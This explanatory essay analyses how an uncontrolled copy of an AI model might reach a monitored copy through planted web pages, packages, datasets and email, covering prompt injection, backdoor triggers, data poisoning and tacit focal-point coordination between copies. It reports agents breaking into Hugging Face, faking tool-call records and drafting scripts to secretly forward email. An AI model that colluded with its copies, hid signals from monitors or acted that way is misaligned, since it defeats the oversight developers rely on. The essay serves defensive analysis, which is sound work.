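# How an uncontrolled copy of an AI model could reach a monitored copy through the data it reads

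## The free copy, the monitored model and the data between them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) defines them as the numbers that store what the model learned. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore guard the weights of their strongest models and sell access instead, so that they can monitor what the models do and switch them off.

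Suppose a copy of the model runs on machines the developer does not control, while the developer keeps running the same model for its customers and staff. The outside copy cannot contact the developer's copies directly, but it can publish text that they might later read. Those copies read many web pages, software packages and documents that customers upload. The developer also collects text from the public web to train its next model, so the outside copy's writing could end up in that training data too.

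A free copy is an instance of a model whose weights run outside the developer's control. A monitored model is an instance of the same model, or of a successor, that works under observation for the developer or its customers. Planted data is text or files that the free copy publishes so that a monitored model will read them or a developer will train on them. The questions are whether the free copy could gain anything from planted data, by which routes, and what a defender can do about it.

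### What two copies share

Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a collection of trillions of fragments, and the developer adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Much of that text comes from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses far smaller, mostly private collections of good example answers and of ratings that people or other models give to the model's own answers. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly shapes how it behaves. After training, the weights stay the same until someone changes them.

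An instance is one running session of a model, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. Instances differ in their context, which is the text available to each one: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and any pages or files the instance has opened. Context affects how an instance behaves during its session but doesn't change the weights. Outside text can therefore affect one instance by entering its context, or every instance of the resulting model by entering training.

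A model's behaviour can be written as a probability distribution p(y | x, θ), where θ is the weights, x is the context and y is the next piece of output. Copying the file copies θ exactly, so for any given x the two copies assign the same probabilities to every possible y. They may still write different sentences, because the software draws y at random from the distribution and because small numerical differences between chips can change the result when two outputs are almost equally likely. But they have the same knowledge, and a passage that sways one will sway the other about as often if the rest of the context is the same.

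That proviso matters because the free copy does not have access to x and cannot observe which instructions, tools and checks currently surround the monitored model. The two also share no experience after copying, so the monitored model has no memory of what the free copy has done, and its weights contain no evidence that a free copy exists.

The match in θ also lasts only until one of the two copies changes. Usually the developer changes one by fine-tuning the model again or replacing it with a successor. A thief who took the weights might fine-tune the stolen copy for their own purposes, and a model might even edit itself. The preprint that The Rio Times covers, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities, describes an openly available model with 27 billion weights that rewrote some of them without any training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen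 maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Nobody had replicated the work by late November 2026, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Researchers at MIT reported earlier that month that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small model by changing 0.016% of its weights, though Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out that the models in that work were thousands of times smaller than Astra. The main reason to expect two copies to drift apart is that the developer releases new versions every few months, and self-editing is a minor reason for now.

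### What monitoring observes

Monitoring normally covers what the model writes to its user, what it does (the commands it runs, the files it opens, the requests it sends over the network) and the reasoning text that current models produce before they answer. Software, often a second model, scans these records and passes the suspicious ones to people. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models, classes real-time monitoring under "AI control". A defender who takes this approach accepts that they may never be certain that the model is sound, and concentrates on detecting and blocking harmful behaviour while the model is running.

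Some monitoring happens long after the model has acted. In July 2026 OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which one of its models could conceivably have reached the internet. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which its model Claude had compromised the production systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for more than two months before the review.

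Agents can also falsify their records. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, and that about one agent in five had researched how to tamper with its own records. The agents did not alter their reasoning text, apparently because they believed nobody recorded it.

There is a respectable argument that monitoring of this sort is enough, whatever a model may have read. A model can do harm only through something it writes or does, and those are the things the monitor watches. For a monitor that enforces a fixed limit, I think the argument is simply right, or nearly so

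An agent that has no permission to send files outside the company is blocked from doing so regardless of what it has read. Most monitoring, however, depends on judgement. A reviewer, human or machine, decides whether an action fits the task and whether the agent's reasoning accounts for it, partly by looking at the agent's inputs. Changing a setting for no visible reason looks odd, but it looks diligent if the manual the agent has just read recommends the change.

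Judgement of this kind depends on the assumption that the inputs were written without the model in mind, or at worst by attackers who know the model only from the outside. A free copy would be a hostile author with inside knowledge, because it could use its own reaction to a page to predict the monitored model's reaction fairly well. The prediction would be imperfect, since the free copy does not know the rest of the monitored model's context, but ordinary attackers on a closed model have no comparable way to predict its reactions.

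The monitor is often a model too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, describes a password that strips away a model's safeguards. The note points out that an attacker could use it to hijack the monitoring models that might report the attack. If the monitor and the model it watches share weights, a single text could work on both.

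### One web page, four uses

The differences between the four kinds of planted data are easiest to see in a single example, such as a web page about restoring old radios. The page has photographs, a list of parts and a paragraph on cleaning the contacts, and a person reading it would find it dull and correct.

The page could carry a message, which is planted data that informs a reader who already wants to cooperate. For instance, its material on radios could include the fact that a free copy exists. A monitored model opens the page while helping a user with a repair. The page contains no instructions. A model that doesn't want to help a free copy might find the fact interesting or mention it to the operator.

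One added sentence turns the page into a prompt injection, which is planted data that gets a model to follow an instruction its operator did not give. The sentence might be an instruction for any AI system that reads the page to forward the user's correspondence to a stranger. This can work even if the model has no sympathy with the page's author, because the user's request and the contents of the page both reach the model as text in the same context, and the model can make a mistake about which of them has authority.

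Developers train their models to resist such instructions, and the training may have side effects. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after a context reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour stemmed from training against prompt injection, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports.

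A third version of the page contains only a phrase that earlier training taught the model to react to, with no facts or instructions. The phrase is called a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne note that a trigger can be an ordinary phrase or a random string, and that a model might also respond to circumstances, such as signs that it is working on government software. Testers who never come across the trigger will see the model behave normally. The phrase has this effect only if someone has already tampered with the model's training.

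Forethought distinguishes a loyalty that a password activates from one that is always active, so no password has to be delivered. In its password scenario, an insider slips the password into a code base or a model's standing instructions. Each instance that sees the password passes it on to the instances it deals with, until most of them have it.

Finally, the page could be a poisoned training example. Data poisoning means putting examples into training data to change the resulting model. A developer's web crawler could collect the page without any deployed model opening it. If the developer then trains a successor on it, the page and others like it shift the successor's weights. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning from outside as a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker cannot control whether the data survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the intended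 effect.

Both works name a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, as a possible poisoner. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among four threat actors, alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations, and rate nation-states the most likely. Forethought lists "a misaligned AI system" with foreign powers and company employees, and allows for combinations of them. Neither mainly has a free copy in mind. Banerjee and Aarne focus on a model that already does coding and research inside an AI company, which gives it ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training. They think current models probably lack the intelligence and situational awareness to do this. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

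A free copy would be in a worse position to tamper with training data than a model with inside access. Most fine-tuning data is private, and Banerjee and Aarne say an attacker generally needs inside access to reach it, with exceptions such as users' ratings of answers. The free copy would therefore be limited mainly to pretraining data, whose sources an outsider can reach but which offers the least control over the result.

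For defence, the most important distinction is between a model that is tricked and one that is willing. A prompt injection works against the model's own aims, so a model that notices the trick has good reason to report it, and better training makes it notice more often. A message from the free copy works only on a model that already leans towards the free copy. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not help when the page contains no instructions, and a willing model that notices the message has a reason to keep quiet. The problem in that case is the model's leaning, which existed before anyone published the page.

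Triggers and poisoned examples don't fit neatly into the distinction between a model that is tricked by what it reads and one that decides to help. A model with a backdoor does what somebody else trained it to do. Poisoning could in principle produce a model that is willing to help, which is roughly what Banerjee and Aarne call a "secret loyalty", where a model schemes for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data alone could instil such complex behaviour.

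### Five conditions

For planted data to work, all of the following must hold:

1. A free copy exists and can publish.
2. An input pathway is open. An input pathway is a route by which outside text reaches a model, such as web search, a code package or a document store.
3. The monitored model actually reads the planted data, or the developer actually trains on it.
4. The model recognises the planted data for what it is, or learns from it what the free copy intended.
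5. The model acts on it, and nothing stops the action.

The probability that the whole pathway works is the product of five factors, each conditional on those before it, so it can never exceed the smallest of them. A defender who reliably blocks any one condition therefore blocks the pathway. But publishing takes little effort, and a free copy could try many times, so even a small chance per page could add up to a large one. If each of n pages had an independent chance q of passing conditions two to four, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in a thousand and a thousand pages, that comes to about 63%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real attempts would not be independent, because a filter that catches one page tends to catch its near-duplicates.

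Repetition helps much less with the fifth condition. A message can meet that condition only if the monitored copy shares the free copy's aims. An aligned model, one whose aims fit its developer's, could ignore the message or report it, and each additional message would give it another chance to raise the alarm.

Whether the monitored model is likely to share the free copy's aims depends on how that copy got out. There are strong grounds for suspecting the monitored model only if the free copy escaped by itself and its weights are unchanged, because whatever led it to act against its developer is then present in both models. If a thief took the weights and fine-tuned them, the hostility may exist only in the thief's version. If the thief instructed the copy to behave as it does, the hostility comes from the copy's context and is absent from the monitored model.

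Even then, a tendency is a probability that changes with context. ITWeb reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July evaluation attacked Hugging Face. Some remarked that the attack fell outside their brief and joined in anyway, while a few refused. These agents behaved differently even though they came from the same developer and were working on the same evaluation. A free copy could therefore count on only some instances to cooperate, and only in some contexts. One willing instance might be enough to start something, though any instance that refused might expose it.

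### Whether any free copy exists

Read literally, the first condition already holds for some models. People all over the world download open-weight models and run copies that the developers do not control. But each copy normally has an operator who decides what it does. The harder case is a copy of a closed frontier model, or a copy of any model running without an operator.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. AI agents had done two of these by October 2026, breaking out of the environments meant to hold them and breaking into other people's systems. Sourbut calls the other two, full escape and infiltrating an organisation from within, hypothetical but perhaps close to happening. A free copy that got out by its own efforts would be an example of full escape.

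*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replication tests in 2026, strong models could complete a simplified version of the process from end to end. Models small enough to run on cheap devices managed many of the steps but had trouble combining them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier found that none of seven frontier models could perform all the component tasks of its replication benchmark. In a separate, later study, end-to-end success rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to a researcher quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

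None of this amounts to an escape. In Anthropic's network test, the strong model ran on a separate server and installed a different, much smaller model on each target rather than copying itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* stresses this limit. Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, also objected to the word "self-replicating" in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* The test network was emulated and the security hole was trivial. He still expects self-replicating models to arrive. Zhou and Freeman think small models could match the stronger ones on their test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, would have guessed the summer of 2027.

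No confirmed case of a free copy of a closed frontier model had become public by late November 2026. The best-known incidents don't qualify because somebody was running the agents. OpenAI's July agents, which had found a shared channel for messages, used computing power that nobody had given them, but they earned no money and bought no machines. OpenAI began shutting the runs down on 19 July. According to ITWeb, everything an agent would need to pay its own way is already for sale, so supporting itself may be less of an obstacle than it looks. A copy held by a thief would not need to support itself.

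An agent without a visible owner is weak evidence of a free copy. In October 2026 a volunteer group called Swarmchasers published its findings on a fleet of agents that had been probing protected systems to learn which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Tencent, whose cloud the agents ran on, then confirmed that they came from evaluations of other companies' models, according to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*. The case also suggests that the absence of confirmed escapes is only limited evidence that none have happened. The volunteers, most of whom had met at a hackathon, found the fleet before its operator said anything in public, and they expect that there are more such fleets still undiscovered. A free copy that was trying to stay free would presumably be harder to find than these agents were.

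## Whether two copies could settle on the same signal without talking

A monitored model can act on planted data only if it finds and recognises the data. The two copies cannot agree on a place or a sign beforehand, so the free copy would have to guess where a copy of itself would look, and the monitored model would have to guess where a copy of itself would publish. People can be good at such guessing games, and three research groups reported testing language models on them in 2026.

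### Focal points

Suppose two people must each call heads or tails without talking, and both win a prize if their calls match. The prize is the same for either side of the coin, but most people call heads, so most pairs win. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this game in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and attributed the result to focal points, which are options that separate agents choose because each expects the other to find them the obvious choice.

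The gain over chance can be large. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that a player who picks at random among n options matches the partner with probability 1/n, whatever the partner does, and that no other strategy guarantees more. With a hundred options, that is 1%. If players win by choosing differently, random choice succeeds with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 99%. To match more often than chance, players have to use the options' names.

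Economists distinguish several ways two players can settle on the same option without talking. They may have the same habits and pick the same thing without trying (primary salience). Each may guess what the other would pick out of habit (secondary salience). Or both may look for a rule that singles out one option, as when two people who have to find each other in Paris go to the Eiffel Tower (Schelling salience). Shared habits can lead players to the same choice even if they don't know they are playing, which matters here because nobody has told the monitored model about a free copy.

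### Counting matches

The coordination index measures how often a group of choosers agrees. If there are n choosers and m_j of them pick option j, then

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the options. This is the chance that two different choosers, drawn at random, picked the same thing. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, derive it by drawing the two one after the other. The first draw lands on someone who picked option j with probability m_j/n. Of the n − 1 choosers who remain, m_j − 1 also picked j, so the second draw lands on one of them with probability (m_j − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying the two and adding up over all options gives the index.

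If ten runs of one model on one question give A seven times, B twice and C once, the sum is 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 44. Since n(n − 1) is 90, the index is 44/90, or about 0.49. Two of these runs picked at random therefore agree only about half the time, even though seven of the ten answer A.

Agreement between two separate groups is calculated by multiplying each option's share in one group by its share in the other, then adding the products. Suppose ten more runs of the same model, with a different prompt, split 2, 7 and 1. Each group still has an index of 0.49, but agreement between the groups is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.29. A model can choose very consistently under each of two prompts and still make different choices under one than under the other. The free copy and the monitored model have different prompts, so their chance of choosing the same signal depends on agreement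 across prompts, whereas most published results measure agreement under a single prompt.

### How often copies match

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to answer, while others earned a reward for matching another participant's answer or for giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, for a total of 28,800 answers, and no run had any memory of the others.

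| Instruction | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of one model agree far more often than people do. Most of this is habit, since they agree 58% of the time even when they have no reason to. Rewarding them for matching adds 14 percentage points on average, and some of that increase looks deliberate. When models could name any positive number, they chose the number 1 in 5.8% of runs, but when they had to match another model, they chose it in 78.8%.

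Match rates varied widely around the average. Copies of a small DeepSeek model matched 39% of the time, and copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 92% of the time. Gemma's copies also agreed 93% of the time when they were rewarded for differing, so their consistency has little to do with strategy. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when they were trying to match (79%) than when they simply answered (89%). The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, so all these models are at least a year old.

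Copies also have difficulty giving different answers from one another, even though the models could list plenty of valid ones. When the researchers had a model write out up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, agreement between its copies fell to 12%.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, used payoff tables instead of open questions and told every instance that the other players were running the same model. Thirteen models played about 53,000 single-round games. The researchers scored the results against the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The score is (a − N)/(O − N) when a is at least N, where a is the players' joint payoff, N is the joint payoff at the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, and O is the best possible joint payoff. A score of 0 means the players matched the equilibrium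 payoff, and 1 means they reached the best possible one. Results below equilibrium are scored on a separate scale that runs down to −1.

To compare this with the agreement rates, suppose two players each pick one of ten options and each get a point if they match. Together they earn an average of 0.2 points if they pick at random and 2 if they always match. A pair that matches 72% of the time earns an average of 1.44, which gives a score of (1.44 − 0.2)/(2 − 0.2), or about 0.69.

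In two-player games, both hosted models (run on their developers' servers) did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, where each player's own interest conflicts with the best joint result. Scores varied widely among the 11 open-weight models, which were small (1 to 14 billion weights). Several scored below −0.5 when the two players had to choose different actions.

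Team games with four to six agents went much worse. In the coordination game, the best score was 0.13 when each agent had two actions to choose from. Two models reached that score, and one of them dropped to −0.12 with three actions. Only open-weight models played in teams, because running the hosted models would have cost too much, so the results don't show whether a frontier model would fail too. The team results are also less relevant here because an uncontrolled copy needs only one reader and doesn't have to coordinate a group.

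Ballestero and colleagues told some instances that the other player was an identical copy. Matching rose by 1.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The models wrote much more about facing a copy, but their choices hardly changed. The strong two-player scores therefore may not come from a model reasoning "my partner is me, so it will do what I do".

Thinking for longer doesn't seem to help much either. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The paper multiplies the coordination index by the number of options, so random choice gives about 1 and perfect agreement among five options gives 5. On the Amsterdam questions, people who were trying to match scored 1.85, against 2.24 for Meta's Llama models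 and 1.92 for Alibaba's Qwen models. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly beat a mixed group of models. One of these questions offered a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

Raising the reasoning level of OpenAI's GPT-oss models brought no clear improvement in matching and sometimes made it worse. When choosing among five calendar years, people tended to pick 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number. With more reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then picked the first option in the list. This may be because longer reasoning turns up more ways for an option to stand out, each favouring a different option. Ballestero and colleagues also found that reasoning models matched about as often as other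 models. A more capable uncontrolled copy would therefore not necessarily be better at matching, though neither paper rules this out for models newer than those it tested.

### From a shared question to the open internet

In all of these experiments, the researchers asked both players the same short question, which makes matching much easier. Ballestero and colleagues show that two copies of a model without any randomness always match if they receive the same prompt. The free copy and the monitored model would not receive the same prompt, because their contexts differ.

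Even modest differences in context seem to affect whether models match. Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment with models that each acted for a person of a stated age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education. The answers moved closer to human ones, but matching got worse across all pairs of models. Taking the first option in a list is even more fragile, because it produces a match only if both copies see the same list in the same order. Two copies that search the web at different times and for different reasons would rarely do so.

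The players in the experiment also know what kind of thing to choose. A model asked for a city only has to pick the most obvious one, but the two copies would first have to settle on the same kind of place or sign without being told which. The 72% match rate therefore can't be applied to them directly. As an illustration with a made-up figure, if they had a one in five chance of settling on the same kind, and then matched within it as often as in the experiment, their overall chance would be 0.2 × 0.72, or about 14%.

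The number of possible places is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because even a very long list can have an obvious choice. When the models were trying to match each other's answers, two cities accounted for about 80% of their responses, out of thousands in the world. The free copy could also publish in many places, which would raise its chances with little extra effort.

A larger obstacle is that the monitored model may not be trying to coordinate. A model that is fixing a user's software has no reason to look for messages from a copy it has never heard of. Shared habits might partly make up for this. Copies agreed 58% of the time when nobody asked them to match, so the free copy could try to publish where a copy of itself would go anyway. But where a working model goes depends largely on the user's task, which the free copy doesn't know. And a model that comes across the page by accident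 still has to recognize it as a message. The OpenAI agents that found a shared message channel in July had a big advantage because they were all working on the same evaluation.

*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) comes closer to the real situation by having one isolated copy write and another read under a different prompt. Most models struggled once the writer had to avoid obvious signals, though one did well. However, the researchers had told both copies about the game.

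Differences in later training would weaken the match further. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, two copies of one model matched 72% of the time, and two different models 53%. A model and its retrained version would presumably fall somewhere in between, as long as both answered the same question. Aharon and colleagues explain the loss theoretically. If two players rank the options differently by how much they stand out, they may have no obvious choice in common. They can still make the same choice if their rankings agree at the top.

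In one of Aharon and colleagues' tests, models saw terrain maps instead of lists. The maps came from 65 real searches for missing hikers, and the models had to predict where each hiker was found. The best of four prompts about human movement and prominent terrain features reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where a model judged that the hiker was found near a prominent feature, that prompt cut the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Hikers don't choose where to get lost with a searcher in mind, so this understates what two copies could do if both were trying to coordinate. But it suggests that reasoning about what stands out helps only when the target is somewhere that stands out.

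Together, the games are good evidence that copies start with strongly similar habits, but weak evidence that copies could find each other on the open internet, where a single attempt would probably fail. They don't show how many attempts it would take.

### What the copies know, and who else knows it

The copies do have a lot in common from before they separated, including knowledge of which sources are well known, how people usually name and arrange things, and what the public record said about their developer and about models like themselves. Each can also infer that the other has this knowledge. Focal points depend on that inference, because two players can't coordinate on an option just because it seems obvious to one of them.

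Some things are missing from this common stock. It contains nothing that happened after the training data ends, so neither copy can count on the other having heard of a later event. Since sessions leave the weights unchanged, it contains no agreement or password either, unless somebody trained one in as a backdoor. (Traits that pass from one model to another through training data are a separate matter.)

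Everything the copies share is in the weights, which the developer also has. The developer can start its own instances, describe the free copy's situation to them, and ask where they would publish. It can also describe the monitored copy's situation and ask where they would look. By repeating this thousands of times, the developer can learn how often the instances choose each place, then watch or block the most common ones.

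Predictable choices make it easier for the copies to meet, but also for the developer to watch the right places. Suppose the free copy picks one place to publish and the monitored copy picks one place to look, and each chooses place A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. They meet with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%. A developer that watches A and B covers the free copy's choice 90% of the time. If the choices are spread over thousands of places instead, the developer has too many to watch, but the copies will hardly ever meet by guessing. More messages and more readers would help the copies, and the developer can respond by watching more places.

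The free copy might anticipate this and try to avoid whatever the developer's copies would predict. Copies are bad at that, and models that were trying to differ still agreed 27% of the time. Choosing at random works better, since a copy that picked at random from its own list agreed only 4% of the time with a copy that was trying to differ from it. But a random choice would also hide the free copy's message from the monitored model. Any other rule for avoiding the developer would work only if the monitored model also thought of it, and then the developer's copies probably would too.

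### When the developer's prediction fails

The accuracy of the developer's prediction depends on how closely its question matches the free copy's situation. The developer doesn't know what is in the free copy's context, so it has to invent something plausible. The monitored copy doesn't know either, so a mismatch that makes the prediction wrong also tends to keep the two copies from choosing the same signal. The developer is in a better position to predict what the monitored copy will choose, because it has records of what its models read and can rerun them with the same context.

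A harder problem is that models predict their own behaviour badly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations to measure how often models did things such as give up a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict those rates. They tested 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none, was 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. When models were asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.28. Models also understated their harmful behaviour more when asked about themselves.

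How much this weakens the developer's prediction depends on what the developer asks. When a copy plays a matching game, its answer is the behaviour being predicted, so the developer can record it without relying on the model's self-knowledge. Whether a monitored model would look for a message at all, or help a free copy after finding one, depends on its disposition, and Blandfort and Pawar's results give little reason to trust what the model says about that. Running copies through made-up scenarios that resemble the real one gave an average correlation of only 0.14. The correlation was much higher, 0.56, on the evaluation of agents acting against their operators, which is the closest of the nine to helping a free copy. But that is only one evaluation, and the low average is a reason not to rely on approximate scenarios.

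Other work has found more support for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments and concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models. One group whose work it covers attributes this to similarity, since a model predicts similar models well and is most similar to itself. The developer can use its own copy as a predictor whether or not similarity is the reason. But explaining an answer already given is easier to get right than forecasting what an agent will do over a long task, which may partly explain why these findings look so different from Blandfort and Pawar's.

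The copy may also realise that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal states of each of the six models it examined. The classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can tell the difference may not act on it, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model which detects a test could behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. Either would mislead a developer. Asking a model where it would look for a secret message makes the purpose of the test fairly obvious, and a model that wanted to help a free copy would have a motive to name the wrong places.

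How often this happens in practice is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", and mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. It also cites work from 2026 in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In another experiment it describes, researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The developer has the access to try this on its own copies. Instead of asking the copies, it can also search the logs of ordinary sessions for visits that the user's task doesn't explain.

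Finally, the prediction fails if the weights no longer match. If someone has retrained the free copy, the developer's instances may be poor stand-ins for it, and the developer and the monitored model both lose their insight into it. Retraining the developer's instance to predict itself better carries a similar risk, since Blandfort and Pawar found that such training changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict. Even when the weights differ, if the free copy works for someone who already knows what the monitored models read, such as a former employee of the developer, it could publish there without having to guess.

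## What a deployed model reads and who can write to it

An uncontrolled copy that guesses badly about what a monitored copy will read could still reach one, because a developer's instances together open far more pages and files than any single instance does. Outside text reaches a deployed model (one already in use) through seven main pathways: web pages, code, public datasets, documents and mail, retrieval corpora, persistent memory and the output of other agents. These pathways differ in who can write to them and in what determines whether a model reads a given text.

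### How reads add up

The formula for repeated attempts applies to reading too. Let p be the probability that a page contains planted data when a model opens it, and let n be the number of pages that all the monitored instances open. If the reads are independent, the chance of at least one encounter is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one in every 100,000 pages a model reads contains planted data (an invented figure). The chance that it has read at least one such page is about 1% after 1,000 pages and about 86% after 200,000. One person's assistant might take months to read 1,000 pages, but all the instances of a popular model would together read 200,000 very quickly.

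p depends on what models open, and only loosely on how much planted data exists. If no search engine shows the planted pages, p stays close to zero even if there are a million of them. A single planted paragraph could raise p noticeably if it is on a page that thousands of models open.

The outcomes of real reads also tend to be correlated. For example, the free copy might have written about only one subject, with a 50% chance that the monitored models ever work on it. p is 2 in 100,000 if they do and zero if they don't. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but 200,000 reads now give only about a 49% chance of an encounter.

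A message also fails if the model that reads it takes it for an ordinary page. With the original figures, if one in a hundred readers recognised the message, there would be about a 2% chance that any of the 200,000 reads led to recognition.

### Live web pages and search results

Anyone can put up a website within minutes, and many existing sites accept comments, reviews, forum posts or wiki edits from strangers. An uncontrolled copy would need no special access to publish in either way.

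Getting a model to open the page is harder. A model with a search tool writes a query, receives a list of titles and short extracts, and opens a few of the results. The search engine's ranking therefore largely determines which pages the model opens, and a new site with no links to it usually ranks badly. A paragraph on an established site benefits from that site's ranking but has to get past its moderators. Models also follow links and open addresses that users give them, which bypasses the ranking.

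A model can read new text on a web page immediately if it opens the page's address directly. If it relies on a search engine, it can't find the text until the engine has visited the page, which may take anywhere from minutes to weeks. The text stays available as long as the page does, and archives may keep copies after that.

The agent's log normally records the address and time of each visit, but not the text itself. The page's owner can change the text afterwards or serve different text to different visitors, so an investigator who opens the same address a month later may see something harmless. To establish what the model read, the log must store the text or a hash of it (a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does). The website's server also keeps a log, so whoever runs the site can see that something fetched the page, but often not which model.

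### Code repositories and packages

Coding agents read large amounts of text that strangers wrote. Public repositories contain instructions, comments and documentation as well as code, and anyone with an account can usually open an issue on someone else's project. Registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript let any account holder publish a package, a bundle of code that others can install.

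The user's project largely determines what the agent reads. If the project depends on a package, the agent installs it with all its direct and indirect dependencies, and may open their files when something breaks. It may be that nobody on the project has looked at most of these files. An uncontrolled copy that publishes a new package has to wait for someone to adopt it, but an issue it opens on a popular project reaches any agent that works through that project's issues.

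A new package version is usually available within minutes. But many projects fix the exact versions they use, so the text arrives only when someone updates the package, and it stays until the next update. This pathway leaves a good record compared with the others. Registries don't let a publisher replace a released version under the same number, and the project's own files often record the version and its hash. A repository's history shows what changed and when, although the author's name in it may be false.

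A malicious package can also do damage when it runs, even if no model reads it. This problem is older than planted data, and security teams already scan packages for harmful code. Those scans would be unlikely to flag a comment that contains only information for a reader.

### Public datasets

Anyone with an account can upload datasets to hosting sites such as Hugging Face, and anyone can download them. These datasets matter to a free copy mainly because models are trained on them, but deployed models read them too. An analyst may ask an agent to find a dataset, check its quality and draw some charts. The agent reads the description, the column names and a small sample of rows, then processes the rest with a program, so the remaining text never enters the model's context.

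Data planted in row 800,000 of a dataset would probably go unread, while text in the dataset's description would reach nearly every model that opened it. Uploads appear immediately and can stay for years, because researchers like to use the same version as earlier work. The hosting site usually keeps a history of changes, and the analyst's copy preserves what the agent saw.

### Documents, mail and tickets

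Email makes it easier than usual to reach a particular model, because the sender chooses the recipient. Anyone who knows an address can write to it, and anyone can fill in a customer-support form. If a company has a model read every incoming ticket, a stranger's text enters the model's context within seconds, without having to compete with other text to be read. Shared documents, calendar invitations and uploaded CVs work in much the same way.

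EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an injected instruction to extract data without any action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

The sender of an email must know which organisations use the monitored model and for what. Each email reaches only one organisation, which limits how many instances see it. Companies tend to keep emails and tickets for years, along with the time of arrival and details of the sending server, so the sender leaves a strong trace even under a false name. An uncontrolled copy that wanted to stay hidden would therefore have a reason to prefer the web.

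### Retrieval corpora

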